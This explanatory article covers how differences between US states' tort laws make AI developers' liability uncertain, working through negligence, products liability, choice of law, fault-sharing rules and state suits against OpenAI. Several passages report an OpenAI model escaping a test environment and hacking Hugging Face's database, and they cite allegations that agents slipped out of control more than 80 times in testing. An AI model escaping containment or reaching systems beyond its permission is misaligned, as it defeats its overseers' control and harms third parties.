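# Differences between US states' tort laws as a source of legal uncertainty for AI developers

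## Why tort law differs by state and what RAND concluded for AI developers

Tort law lets people sue for compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them, except where the wrong is a breach of contract. In the United States it is mostly state law, so a developer (a company that builds AI models) faces fifty related but separate sets of rules. Those rules differ on points that matter for AI, and they share a central standard, "reasonable care", that juries apply case by case. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that developers already face considerable liability under these rules and that its extent is hard to predict.

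Suppose a company releases a general-purpose AI model without checking how much it could help with a cyberattack, and without safeguards against that use. Months later, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm. The worm spreads through hospital networks in Arizona, Vermont and several other states, shutting down patient monitors and injuring patients. If the criminal has no money, what does the developer owe the patients?

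The example adapts one from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), in which the worm damages only property. It became less hypothetical in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later article by Ramakrishnan, the RAND report's lead author, recounts the episode. What the developer owes depends on which state's law governs each patient's claim, and then on how a jury judges the developer's precautions.

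### Who makes tort law

Judges made most tort law, working out its main principles one case at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. State legislatures and Congress later added statutes. Lawyers call the judge-made part common law. A judge with a new kind of dispute looks at how earlier courts in the state decided similar ones, and the new decision then guides the next judge. A legislature can change the result by passing a statute. At trial, the judge explains the legal standard, and the jury decides whether the defendant met it.

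Each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's tort law, and the US Supreme Court generally cannot overrule it on a question of state law alone. Federal courts hear many tort suits, often because the parties come from different states, but they apply state law and try to predict what the state's highest court would do. So if the developer wins in Arizona, that settles very little in Vermont. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could pass a statute displacing state law completely or in part, but would have to base it on a power in the Constitution, such as its power over interstate commerce.

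### Negligence and products liability

The patients would most likely sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care when the law requires it. They would have to prove four things.

- Duty: the developer owed them reasonable care. Courts impose this duty by default toward everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, so the patients need no contract with the developer.
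- Breach: the developer fell short of that care, for instance by skipping tests that a reasonable developer would have run. Jurors consider how likely the harm looked beforehand, how severe it would be and what precautions were available.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the criminal could have written the same worm with a rival's model, the claim may fail here. The link must also be direct enough to justify holding the developer responsible. Lawyers call this proximate cause, and it usually turns on foreseeability, that is, on whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated this kind of harm.
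- Damage: the patients suffered a kind of harm that courts recognise. Bodily injury and property damage qualify. Lost revenue on its own often does not, so a hospital that merely lost bookings would have a much weaker claim.

An injured person can also sue under products liability law, which makes sellers pay for harm caused by defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. The person generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that controls household devices and starts a fire by switching on a stove while the resident is asleep. In a negligence suit, the resident would have to show that the developer built or tested the agent carelessly. In a products liability suit, the resident could instead argue that an agent that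 lights an unattended stove is defective, however careful the developer was.

That argument works only if the agent is a "product", and courts have not settled whether it is. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues observed that the few courts to consider software had mostly held that it is not a product, except where a manufacturer had built it into a physical object. A stove with the agent inside would probably count, but an agent that runs in the cloud and sends commands to the stove might not. In 2026 Ramakrishnan still found no state court that had clearly resolved the question. A federal judge in Florida allowed a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed in 2025, but the company agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so no appeals court will decide the question in those cases.

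Even if every state classified AI models as products, the results could differ, because products liability combines strict rules with rules closer to negligence, and the mix varies by state. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* argues for more consistency between states.

### What RAND found

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, and his co-authors wrote for developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training. They covered only large-scale harm, whether caused by a model or by a person with a model's help. About twelve of the report's 65 pages cover negligence, more than any other subject, according to its table of contents. Shorter chapters cover the nature of tort law, products liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities (such as storing explosives in a populated area, where even a careful defendant must pay) and public nuisance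 (interference with rights that the public shares). The last chapter covers two possible defences under federal law: the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, and Section 230, a statute that protects online platforms from liability for content they host.

RAND found that AI developers already have the ordinary duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, and would have it even if no legislature ever passed a law about AI liability. In 2026 Ramakrishnan likewise described negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, though he pointed to gaps in it. Courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against a careless developer. The hospital patients do not have this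 problem because their injuries are physical.

RAND describes developers' liability as "considerable", particularly for those that skip rigorous safety procedures, but its key findings give no dollar figure or probability. The conclusion is based on legal reasoning about how existing rules would apply, because in 2024 there was little or no case law on companies that develop general-purpose models.

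RAND expected the sharpest disagreement over third-party misuse, where someone other than the developer uses the model to do harm, carelessly or on purpose. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling another person to cause harm if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. But RAND calls foreseeability a "pliable concept". In practice, some courts require that the misuse be especially easy to foresee, and some refuse to impose liability even for plainly foreseeable misuse.

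In the hospital case, the patients' lawyers would point out that experts have warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks for years and that leading developers take precautions against them. RAND thought such facts would favour the patients, but that the developer could benefit from the fact that many AI risks were new and had not yet materialised. The developer's argument is weaker now than in 2024, at least for hacking.

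RAND compares AI developers to gun manufacturers. Courts in different states have reached markedly different positions on whether a gun manufacturer can be liable when a buyer misuses its product. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that where judges have shielded manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, they have done so partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable or too difficult for courts to administer. The analogy is imperfect. A general-purpose model has far more harmless uses than a gun, which gives a judge more reason to worry about discouraging its sale. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, which a gun manufacturer cannot do. A judge could reasonably give more weight to either fact, so courts in different states may also disagree about AI developers' liability.

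Finally, one disaster can produce many lawsuits, since patients in each state could sue separately, possibly under different liability rules. Complex choice-of-law rules determine which state's law applies to each claim. RAND notes that the cost and risk of defending so many lawsuits give a developer or its insurer a strong reason to settle before any verdict.

### Variation between states and unpredictability within one

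RAND's finding that tort liability is uncertain involves two separate problems. States have different rules, and even within a single state, nobody can be sure how a jury will apply a standard as broad as "reasonable care" to a new technology.

The best evidence of variation comes from ordinary negligence cases, where Abungu describes a split over foreseeability. Most state courts consider whether harm was foreseeable when they decide whether a defendant owed a duty, but courts in Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky no longer do. This affects who decides foreseeability, because judges rule on duty, while juries normally rule on breach and proximate cause. In Vermont, the judge would decide foreseeability as part of duty and could therefore end the patients' case before a jury hears it, whereas in Arizona the jury would decide it.

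States that keep foreseeability in the duty question also frame it differently, a point Abungu draws from law professor Jonathan Cardi's 2011 survey of every US jurisdiction. Most courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. In an AI case, they might ask whether the developer could have foreseen that a worm written with its model would disable this hospital's monitors and hurt this patient. A handful of courts consistently ask a broader question, and would consider only whether releasing the model created a general risk of harmful cyberattacks. The developer has a decent chance of showing it owed no duty under the narrow question, but a poor chance under the broad one.

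Tort law would remain unpredictable even if all fifty states adopted Arizona's rule, because two juries could hear the same evidence about the same skipped tests and disagree about whether a reasonable developer would have run them. Appeals courts can reduce some of the uncertainty over time by settling open legal questions for their states, such as whether a model is a product. This happens slowly because tort suits can take years and most viable claims settle before judgment. The uncertainty about how juries will decide will remain as long as the standard stays broad.

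Some invented numbers make the difference plainer. Suppose 100 patients lose $1 million each, half of them in one state and half in another.

If courts in one state always hold developers liable for this kind of misuse and courts in the other never do, the developer owes $50 million, and a competent lawyer could say so the day after the accident. Before the accident, the developer was uncertain only about where the patients would be. Suppose instead that both states have the same rule and juries in each find for the patient half the time. The expected liability is still $50 million, but legal research can't predict how any given trial will end.

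A uniform national rule would remove the variation between states, but verdicts would still be hard to predict if the rule were "take reasonable care" and juries applied it. A state statute that lists the tests a careful developer must run makes verdicts easier to predict only in that state, and may add to the variation between states. For example, California has enacted a statute that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, which makes the law clearer there but creates another possible difference from other states.

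Efforts to persuade state courts to adopt common rules have had limited success. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of tort law. Its most recent summary of negligence law, like Arizona law, excludes foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, but most state courts have not adopted this approach. The Institute is now working on principles of civil liability for AI, with Ramakrishnan among the participants, but courts won't have to follow those either.

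### What RAND recommended

RAND says policymakers "may wish to" clarify or modify the liability standards for AI developers, develop complementary regulatory standards, or do both. Clarifying the law would let developers know in advance what will count as reasonable care, or who pays when several companies contributed to the harm, while modifying it can make developers liable for more or less than they are now. RAND also suggests that legislation could create a well-tailored regulatory regime, or set minimum safety requirements for kinds of AI development that pose especially serious risks to national security or public welfare. It encourages safety-minded developers, policymakers and advocates to publicise good safety procedures and have industry bodies adopt them formally, since courts look to industry practice when they judge whether a developer was careful.

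These recommendations address unpredictability more directly than variation among states. The key findings do not specify whether Congress or the state legislatures should act, and they do not recommend preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. None of the report's chapter or section headings is about preemption, although the chapter on Section 230 covers a federal statute that can already block some state claims. Using RAND's findings to argue for or against a preemption bill therefore requires a step that the findings do not contain.

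## How to estimate a developer's liability for one incident in several states

RAND did not estimate what a developer might owe after an accident, so anyone who needs an estimate has to work it out state by state.

This example is an accident involving a careless user instead of the criminal. A developer in California sells access to a model. A small firm that services battery chargers lets an agent built on the model change the chargers' settings overnight, unsupervised, and the agent switches off a temperature limit. Fires destroy four warehouses, one each in Maryland, Arizona, Massachusetts and Texas. Each warehouse has a different owner, who loses $10 million of property. The service firm has no money and no insurance. Every owner had ignored a reminder to test the manual cut-off.

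Even if four juries all found the developer 40% at fault, the service firm 50% and the owner 10%, the developer would owe nothing in Maryland and $9 million in Massachusetts on a negligence claim.

### Find where the owners can sue and whose law applies

A company can be sued over almost anything in the state where it has its headquarters or is incorporated. It can also be sued in a state where it does business, if the harm is connected to that business. Tech Justice Law (2025), an advocacy group that litigates against AI companies, relied on OpenAI's California headquarters as the basis for jurisdiction in an amended complaint against the company. So each warehouse owner could probably sue either in their home state or in California.

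A court uses its state's choice-of-law rules to decide which state's tort law governs a claim, and it may have to apply another state's law. Federal courts also apply state law to state-law claims, and since the Supreme Court's 1941 decision in *Klaxon v. Stentor*, they have chosen it using the rules of the state where they sit. These rules differ between states. Maryland is one of roughly ten states that still generally apply the law of the place of injury. Arizona and Texas apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which depends on where the injury and the conduct took place and where the parties are based. California courts apply the law of the state whose policy would suffer most if its law were not applied.

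Which state's law applies can matter more than anything the jury decides. If the Maryland owner sues at home, the court applies Maryland law, and an owner who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing for negligence. If the same owner sues in California and the judge chooses California law, the owner can collect $9 million from the developer. The judge might well choose Maryland law, since the warehouse burned there. But the developer built and tested the model in California, so the owner has a real argument for applying California law.

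The differences between the states' laws remain even if the cases are moved to one federal judge. When a federal court transfers a suit for convenience, the new court normally applies the choice-of-law rules of the state where the suit was filed, so one judge may have to apply four states' laws.

Liability can also depend on whether the victim accepted the developer's terms of service, which may specify which state's law governs or require private arbitration. In October 2024, a judge paused *Battle v. Microsoft*, a suit over the Bing chatbot, for arbitration. The warehouse owners never signed up for the model, so its terms probably don't bind them.

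### Decide whether the model is a "product"

If the model is a product, an owner may be able to win without proving that the developer was careless. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let her products liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on that distinction.

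The ruling in *Garcia* depended on what had allegedly failed, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so an estimate that records only "AI is a product in Florida" misstates the ruling. Its reasoning helps the warehouse owners, because faulty control of the chargers looks more like a defect in an app than a chatbot's opinion does.

Earlier suits over addictive social media show how easily judges can disagree. In 2023 a state judge in Los Angeles rejected products liability claims against the platforms but let negligence claims continue. Weeks later a federal judge in Oakland, handling similar claims, assessed the platforms' features one by one and allowed some products liability claims.

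The safest assumption is still that no state court has clearly settled whether AI models are products, as Ramakrishnan (2026) found, but more rulings should come. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself brought products liability claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law has helped file more than a dozen private suits in California's state courts, which have consolidated many of them. One decision there could affect many California plaintiffs, while a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question nationally by classifying AI systems as products.

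Liability also depends on how the developer supplies the model and which state's law applies. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release and internal use among the areas where products liability has limited scope. Five states (Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia) have never adopted strict liability in tort for defective products, though Massachusetts reaches similar results through warranty law.

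### Ask whether the user's misuse breaks the chain

The service firm's carelessness helps the developer less than a crime would. Courts generally hold that one party's foreseeable carelessness does not excuse another's, and a developer that sells an agent for unattended work should expect someone to leave it unattended. If the intervening act were a deliberate crime, the differences between states over gun manufacturers and foreseeability would matter much more, and the estimate should use a separate probability for each state that the claim fails.

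The developer's knowledge of the particular user can change that chance. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman, named only as Doe, over the conduct of a ChatGPT user who was later charged with making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe alleges that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, that the company acknowledged it as "extremely serious and troubling", and that it did not restrict the account. She is suing for negligence, design defect and failure to warn, and under California's Unfair Competition Law. Where courts ask the narrow question about foreseeability, the victims of an anonymous hacker would struggle to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, but Doe can say that she warned the company herself.

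An estimate can easily count the user's misuse twice. If the misuse breaks the chain of causation, the developer owes nothing. If it doesn't, the misuse matters again only when the jury divides the fault. Suppose a lawyer gives the Massachusetts owner a one-in-three chance of winning. The developer's expected liability there is a third of $9 million, or $3 million. The lawyer should not also lower the developer's 40% share, because the jury already accounted for the firm's carelessness when it set that share.

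Some states don't let a jury assign a share of the fault to a criminal. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a shopping centre's owner reduce its liability by assigning part of the fault to a gunman, although the legislature has since changed the rule for property owners. Arizona allows it, and in 1998 its Supreme Court upheld a verdict that put 25% of the fault for a killing on the killer and 75% on the city of Phoenix, whose emergency operator had mishandled a call for help. If a patient in the hospital worm example loses $1 million and a jury would put 70% of the fault on the hacker, the developer would owe $300,000 in Arizona but could owe the full $1 million in Florida.

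### Apply the fault-sharing rule and any damage cap

A developer that is 40% at fault may pay more or less than 40% of the loss, depending on the state's rules about the victim's own fault and about defendants who can't pay.

At the start of 2026, four states (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia) and the District of Columbia kept contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Ten states, including Arizona and California, only reduced the award by the victim's percentage of fault. Thirty-five also reduced it but awarded nothing if the victim's fault reached a threshold, which was 50% in ten of them and 51% in the other 25. South Dakota had its own test, which depended on whether the victim's negligence was "slight".

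Counts of states are less firm for joint and several liability because it has so many exceptions. About eight states apply it in full, so the victim can collect everything owed from any one defendant at fault. Most of the others use several liability, where each defendant pays only its own share, or apply joint liability only for certain losses or when a defendant's share of the fault exceeds a threshold, which is 50% in Texas.

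| State | Rule for a negligence claim | Developer owes at 40% fault |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Contributory negligence | $0 |
| Arizona | Comparative fault, several liability | $4 million |
| Massachusetts | Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $9 million |
| Texas | Comparative fault, joint liability above 50% | $4 million |

In Massachusetts, the owner loses 10% of the award for its own fault and can collect the remaining $9 million from the developer. The developer then has a claim against the service firm, but that claim is worthless. Across all four states, the developer owes $17 million on losses of $40 million.

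In Texas, a single percentage point of responsibility can change the developer's liability by millions of dollars. If the jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 40% to the firm and 10% to the owner, the developer owes $5 million. If the jury instead assigns 51% to the developer and 39% to the firm, the developer can be made to pay $9 million.

The Maryland figure could change just as easily, because it depends on whether the agent counts as a product. Contributory negligence is generally not a defence to strict products liability in Maryland, so if the court there found that the agent was a defective product, the developer could owe the whole $10 million.

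Other variations need checking before anyone relies on a table like this one. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute, the court divides an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The developer's and owner's faults are in a ratio of 40 to 10, so the developer would pay $8 million and the owner would bear $2 million. Connecticut and Oregon have their own reallocation rules. The result also depends on who counts as one party. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 45% of the fault to an employer and 19% to its employee. The court combined these shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint liability.

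The last step in the estimate is to apply any damage caps. Fewer than a dozen states cap compensation for pain and suffering in ordinary injury suits, although many more do so in medical malpractice cases. Tennessee's cap is $750,000, or $1 million for catastrophic injuries, whereas Arizona's constitution bars the legislature from limiting damages for death or injury. Because these caps limit only the pain-and-suffering part of an award, they could reduce the injured hospital patients' claims in some states but would not affect the warehouse owners' claims for property losses.

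### How jurors might divide the fault

The calculations so far take the jury's percentages as given. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose these percentages when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each person written descriptions of two of four incidents: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan that injured someone, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

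Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay. Some participants learned only rules without a threshold, such as several liability, while the others learned one rule with a threshold.

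Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check for both accidents, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants were more likely to blame the AI where the deployer had contributed to the harm. The AI received some blame in 37% of responses about the data loss, but in under 10% of those about the weight-loss plan.

Three participants each assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, one participant moved its whole share to the deployer, which rose to 55%. Another spread it roughly in proportion, leaving the deployer at 47%. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised both the victim's and the user's. On a $10 million loss in a state where joint liability starts at 51%, the deployer could have to pay $9 million, $4.7 million or $3 million, respectively.

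How often blame shifted away from the deployer depends on who should have received the AI's share. If the deployer should have absorbed all of it, some went elsewhere in 71 of 97 responses (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If it should have been divided in proportion to the other parties' shares, the victim or the user received more than that in only 26 of 95 responses (27%). The lower figure is probably the better measure of bias, since American courts also usually divide the share of a party that can't pay in proportion to the others' shares.

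Telling people the rule rarely led them to move a party's share of fault across a threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 responses (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from participants who had learned only rules without a threshold. Nine of the ten changes helped the victim. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who explained such changes gave new arguments about the accident and did not acknowledge the rule or the money.

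Across all four threshold rules, disclosure raised the share of findings on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. For the 51% joint-liability rule alone, the estimate was 6.8 points and the interval ran from just below zero to almost 15, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. A 2012 study of real verdicts by Eli Best and John Donohue also gives some reason for caution. It found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would eliminate the award.

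Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, partly because the mock jurors in their experiment did not seem to exploit the rule. In the warehouse example, that could raise liability in Arizona from $4 million to $9 million. The experiment offers only modest support for the proposal. Participants worked alone from a short description, without lawyers, witnesses or a jury room. They judged only unintentional harm, and they judged a deployer rather than a separate developer, so the percentages may not apply to a developer whose model a criminal has used.

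### Check for statutes written for AI

California's ban on the autonomy defence, AB 316, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The 36% figure may explain why a defendant would want to blame the system. But the statute does not make the developer liable. In the warehouse suits, the developer could still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame the service firm and the owners. AB 316 also matters only if California law governs the claim, which is determined in the first step of the estimate.

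Colorado's 2026 law is narrower. It applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over consequential decisions that an automated system materially influenced, and it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, replacing the state's earlier AI Act. If a lender's software unlawfully rejected applicants because of their race, the law could determine how much the software's developer owes, but it would not apply to a fire. No US state has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

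### Keep the states' own suits separate

Ten states are now suing OpenAI, but much of what they seek does not belong in a tort estimate because it is not compensation for injured people.

Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, relies most on tort. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts. Four allege deceptive and unfair trade practices under a state statute, and six are tort claims: two for negligence, two for products liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

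Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main claim, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it in *A view from DC*, is that OpenAI violated statutes against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix note that the separately filed complaints share long identical passages. Counting Florida's case, courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel, which may show how much the states' laws differ on the same facts.

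California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the Unfair Competition Law, a statute, and on public nuisance, an old tort that California has written into its Civil Code. Under the statute, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a negligence case, that reply could help OpenAI by suggesting that it was no more careless than its rivals, but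 it could also hurt OpenAI by suggesting that it knew of the danger.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California is seeking a court order, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation, so the fault-sharing rules don't help to predict it. If the court counted 80 misleading statements, the penalty would be $200,000, but if it counted a million misled users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, so it would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses. If those losses were purely financial, a negligence claim could fail in many states.

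## How uncertain liability changes the precautions developers take

A developer chooses its precautions before any accident, when it can only guess which state's law will apply and what a jury will consider reasonable. RAND suggested that this uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and lead others to neglect the liability risks of unsafe development. Even developers that face the same law can react in these different ways.

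### Too much care and too little

In a 1985 working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell showed why uncertain liability changes the precautions people take. They followed it with a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

In their model, a profit-maximising firm chooses a level of care without knowing exactly where a court will set the legal standard. If the court finds that the firm fell short, it pays for all the harm, and otherwise it pays nothing. A firm that may escape liability anyway gains less from preventing harm, which encourages too little care. But extra care also raises the firm's chance of paying nothing. This encourages too much care, because avoiding payment benefits the firm but not society, since the victim bears the loss instead.

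Let L be the expected harm at the level of care that is best for society, and F the firm's chance of liability at that level. Let L′ and F′ be the rates at which L and F rise as the firm takes less care. The firm takes too little care if (1 − F)L′ > F′L, and too much if (1 − F)L′ < F′L.

Suppose a developer can take no care, standard care or extra care. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the percentages are the chances that the developer will have to pay for any harm.

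| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total for society | Developer's cost, harsh juries | Developer's cost, lenient juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 (95%) | 2.5 (25%) |
| Standard | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 (80%) | 3.75 (15%) |
| Extra | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6.2 (5%) | 6.2 (5%) |

Standard care is best for society. If the law clearly held developers liable only when they took less than standard care, the developer would choose standard care because it would cost $3 million, compared with $10 million for no care and $6 million for extra care.

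With harsh juries, the developer chooses extra care. This costs another $3 million and prevents only $1 million of harm, but it cuts the developer's expected payments from $4 million to $200,000. With lenient juries, the developer takes no care. Standard care would prevent $5 million of harm, but it would cost the developer $3 million and save it only $1.75 million in payments.

Developers have to estimate these chances themselves, and RAND warned that some may discount serious risks because of idiosyncratic views. So one developer may prepare for harsh juries while a rival in the same state counts on lenient ones.

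A developer that releases one model nationwide faces a mix of state liability rules. If half of the expected harm falls in a harsh state and half in a lenient one, no care costs the developer $6 million, standard care about $5.4 million and extra care $6.2 million. The developer chooses standard care because the two states' errors happen to offset each other. If Congress applied either state's law nationwide, the developer's precautions would get worse.

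Calfee and Craswell found that firms may take too much or too little care even when courts are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low. Too little care is most likely when the best precautions reduce the risk almost to zero, because firms then gain little by avoiding liability for the small expected harm that remains. Firms that dislike risk tend to take more care.

Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a firm can recover little of its losses from legal uncertainty by adjusting its precautions. They are therefore not surprised that large companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

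### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

The example assumes that the developer can pay for whatever harm it causes. A precaution that costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5% is worth $500 million to society. But a firm with $10 billion can lose only that much, so the precaution is worth just $50 million to the firm, which would rather take the risk. Even if the law were perfectly clear, the firm would need to have at least $40 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

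The leading developers are now far larger than that. Investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars each. A firm that size could lose the full $100 billion, so it would have good reason to buy the precaution.

A developer can't necessarily pay claims equal to its market value, though, because that value depends on the profits investors expect, and a disaster would probably shrink those just as the claims arrived. Smaller developers still couldn't pay large claims, and some possible harms would bankrupt any developer. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, for which compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. At $5 million per death, the developer would owe $5 trillion. Even a developer that could pay in full has little reason to spend more on safety if it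 expects lenient juries.

### What developers can do

RAND advised developers to match the industry's best safety practices. If most developers take a precaution, courts will usually treat a failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. RAND's examples include testing models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how customers use them, and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft. A developer that skips a common practice should replace it with something comparably rigorous. Going beyond common practice also helps, but custom is only evidence of reasonable care, so a jury could still decide that the whole industry was careless.

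Developers can also document their decisions and testing, although the records may help either side in a lawsuit. In its answer in *Raine*, the suit over a 16-year-old's suicide, OpenAI relied on its testing of the model and a published safety scorecard. The parents alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

Insurance turns an unpredictable loss into a predictable premium, up to the policy's limit. It encourages care only if the insurer charges careless developers more or refuses to cover them, and there is little public evidence on whether insurers do this for AI developers.

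Settlement is the other way to limit the uncertainty. Suppose a victim seeks $10 million, both sides think the victim has a 40% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The victim expects to end up with $3 million and the developer expects to lose $5 million, so any settlement between those amounts is better for both. If the victim's lawyer instead puts the chance at 70%, the victim expects $6 million, which is more than the developer expects to lose, and the case will probably go to trial. Uncertainty makes settlement harder when it leads the two sides to disagree about the odds. Settling also leaves the law just as unclear for the next developer.

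### Why fear of suits can discourage testing

A developer that looks for dangers in its model creates evidence that victims can use against it. Ramakrishnan explains that test results may help show that the model caused the harm, and may expose the developer to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) by helping show that it knew of the risk. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods are also tempted to avoid looking for dangers, but federal agencies can investigate them and require them to test their products or disclose hazards. AI developers have no comparable regulator, and much of the expertise needed to find the risks is inside their companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the practices of frontier companies as "often highly opaque".

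Fear of lawsuits can also distort how a developer releases a model. If a hacker uses a model on the developer's own servers, the logs may be enough to prove it, but if the hacker downloads an open-source copy, victims may never be able to show which model was involved. The developer therefore has a legal reason to prefer an open release, even though it is easier to misuse. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury could find the open release itself careless.

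Lawsuits also force out some information, because victims who have to prove carelessness have a reason to investigate. Several complaints against OpenAI, for example, contain detailed allegations about rushed testing. Ramakrishnan still considers the discouraging effect serious. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that failed to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that any liability rule can solve the problem without regulation that applies before harm occurs.

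A developer facing bankruptcy may also take bigger risks. Suppose it has $10 billion and expects to owe $50 billion for a past accident, which would leave its shareholders with nothing. It could rush out a new model that has a 10% chance of earning $60 billion and a 10% chance of causing another disaster. Its shareholders would have $20 billion left if the model earned that money, and would lose nothing more if it caused a disaster. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law might restrain such a developer a little, since reckless behaviour before the trial could turn the jury against it.

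### Stricter liability or a shield against it

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current law is too lenient, because victims have to prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. He wants strict liability and wider use of punitive damages. In the table's example, a strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm however careful it had been, so its costs would match society's and it would choose standard care. The jury wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care, although the parties could still dispute causation.

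In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that courts assess individual precautions when they decide negligence claims. He argues that negligence law doesn't cover the decision to build a dangerous model when nobody knows how to make the model safer. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

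His objection about insolvency is stronger. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer could reduce the chance of disaster to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. Under strict liability, the $10 million option is the cheapest for the developer. Including the expected loss of its assets, that option costs $60 million, compared with $75 million and $205 million for the other two.

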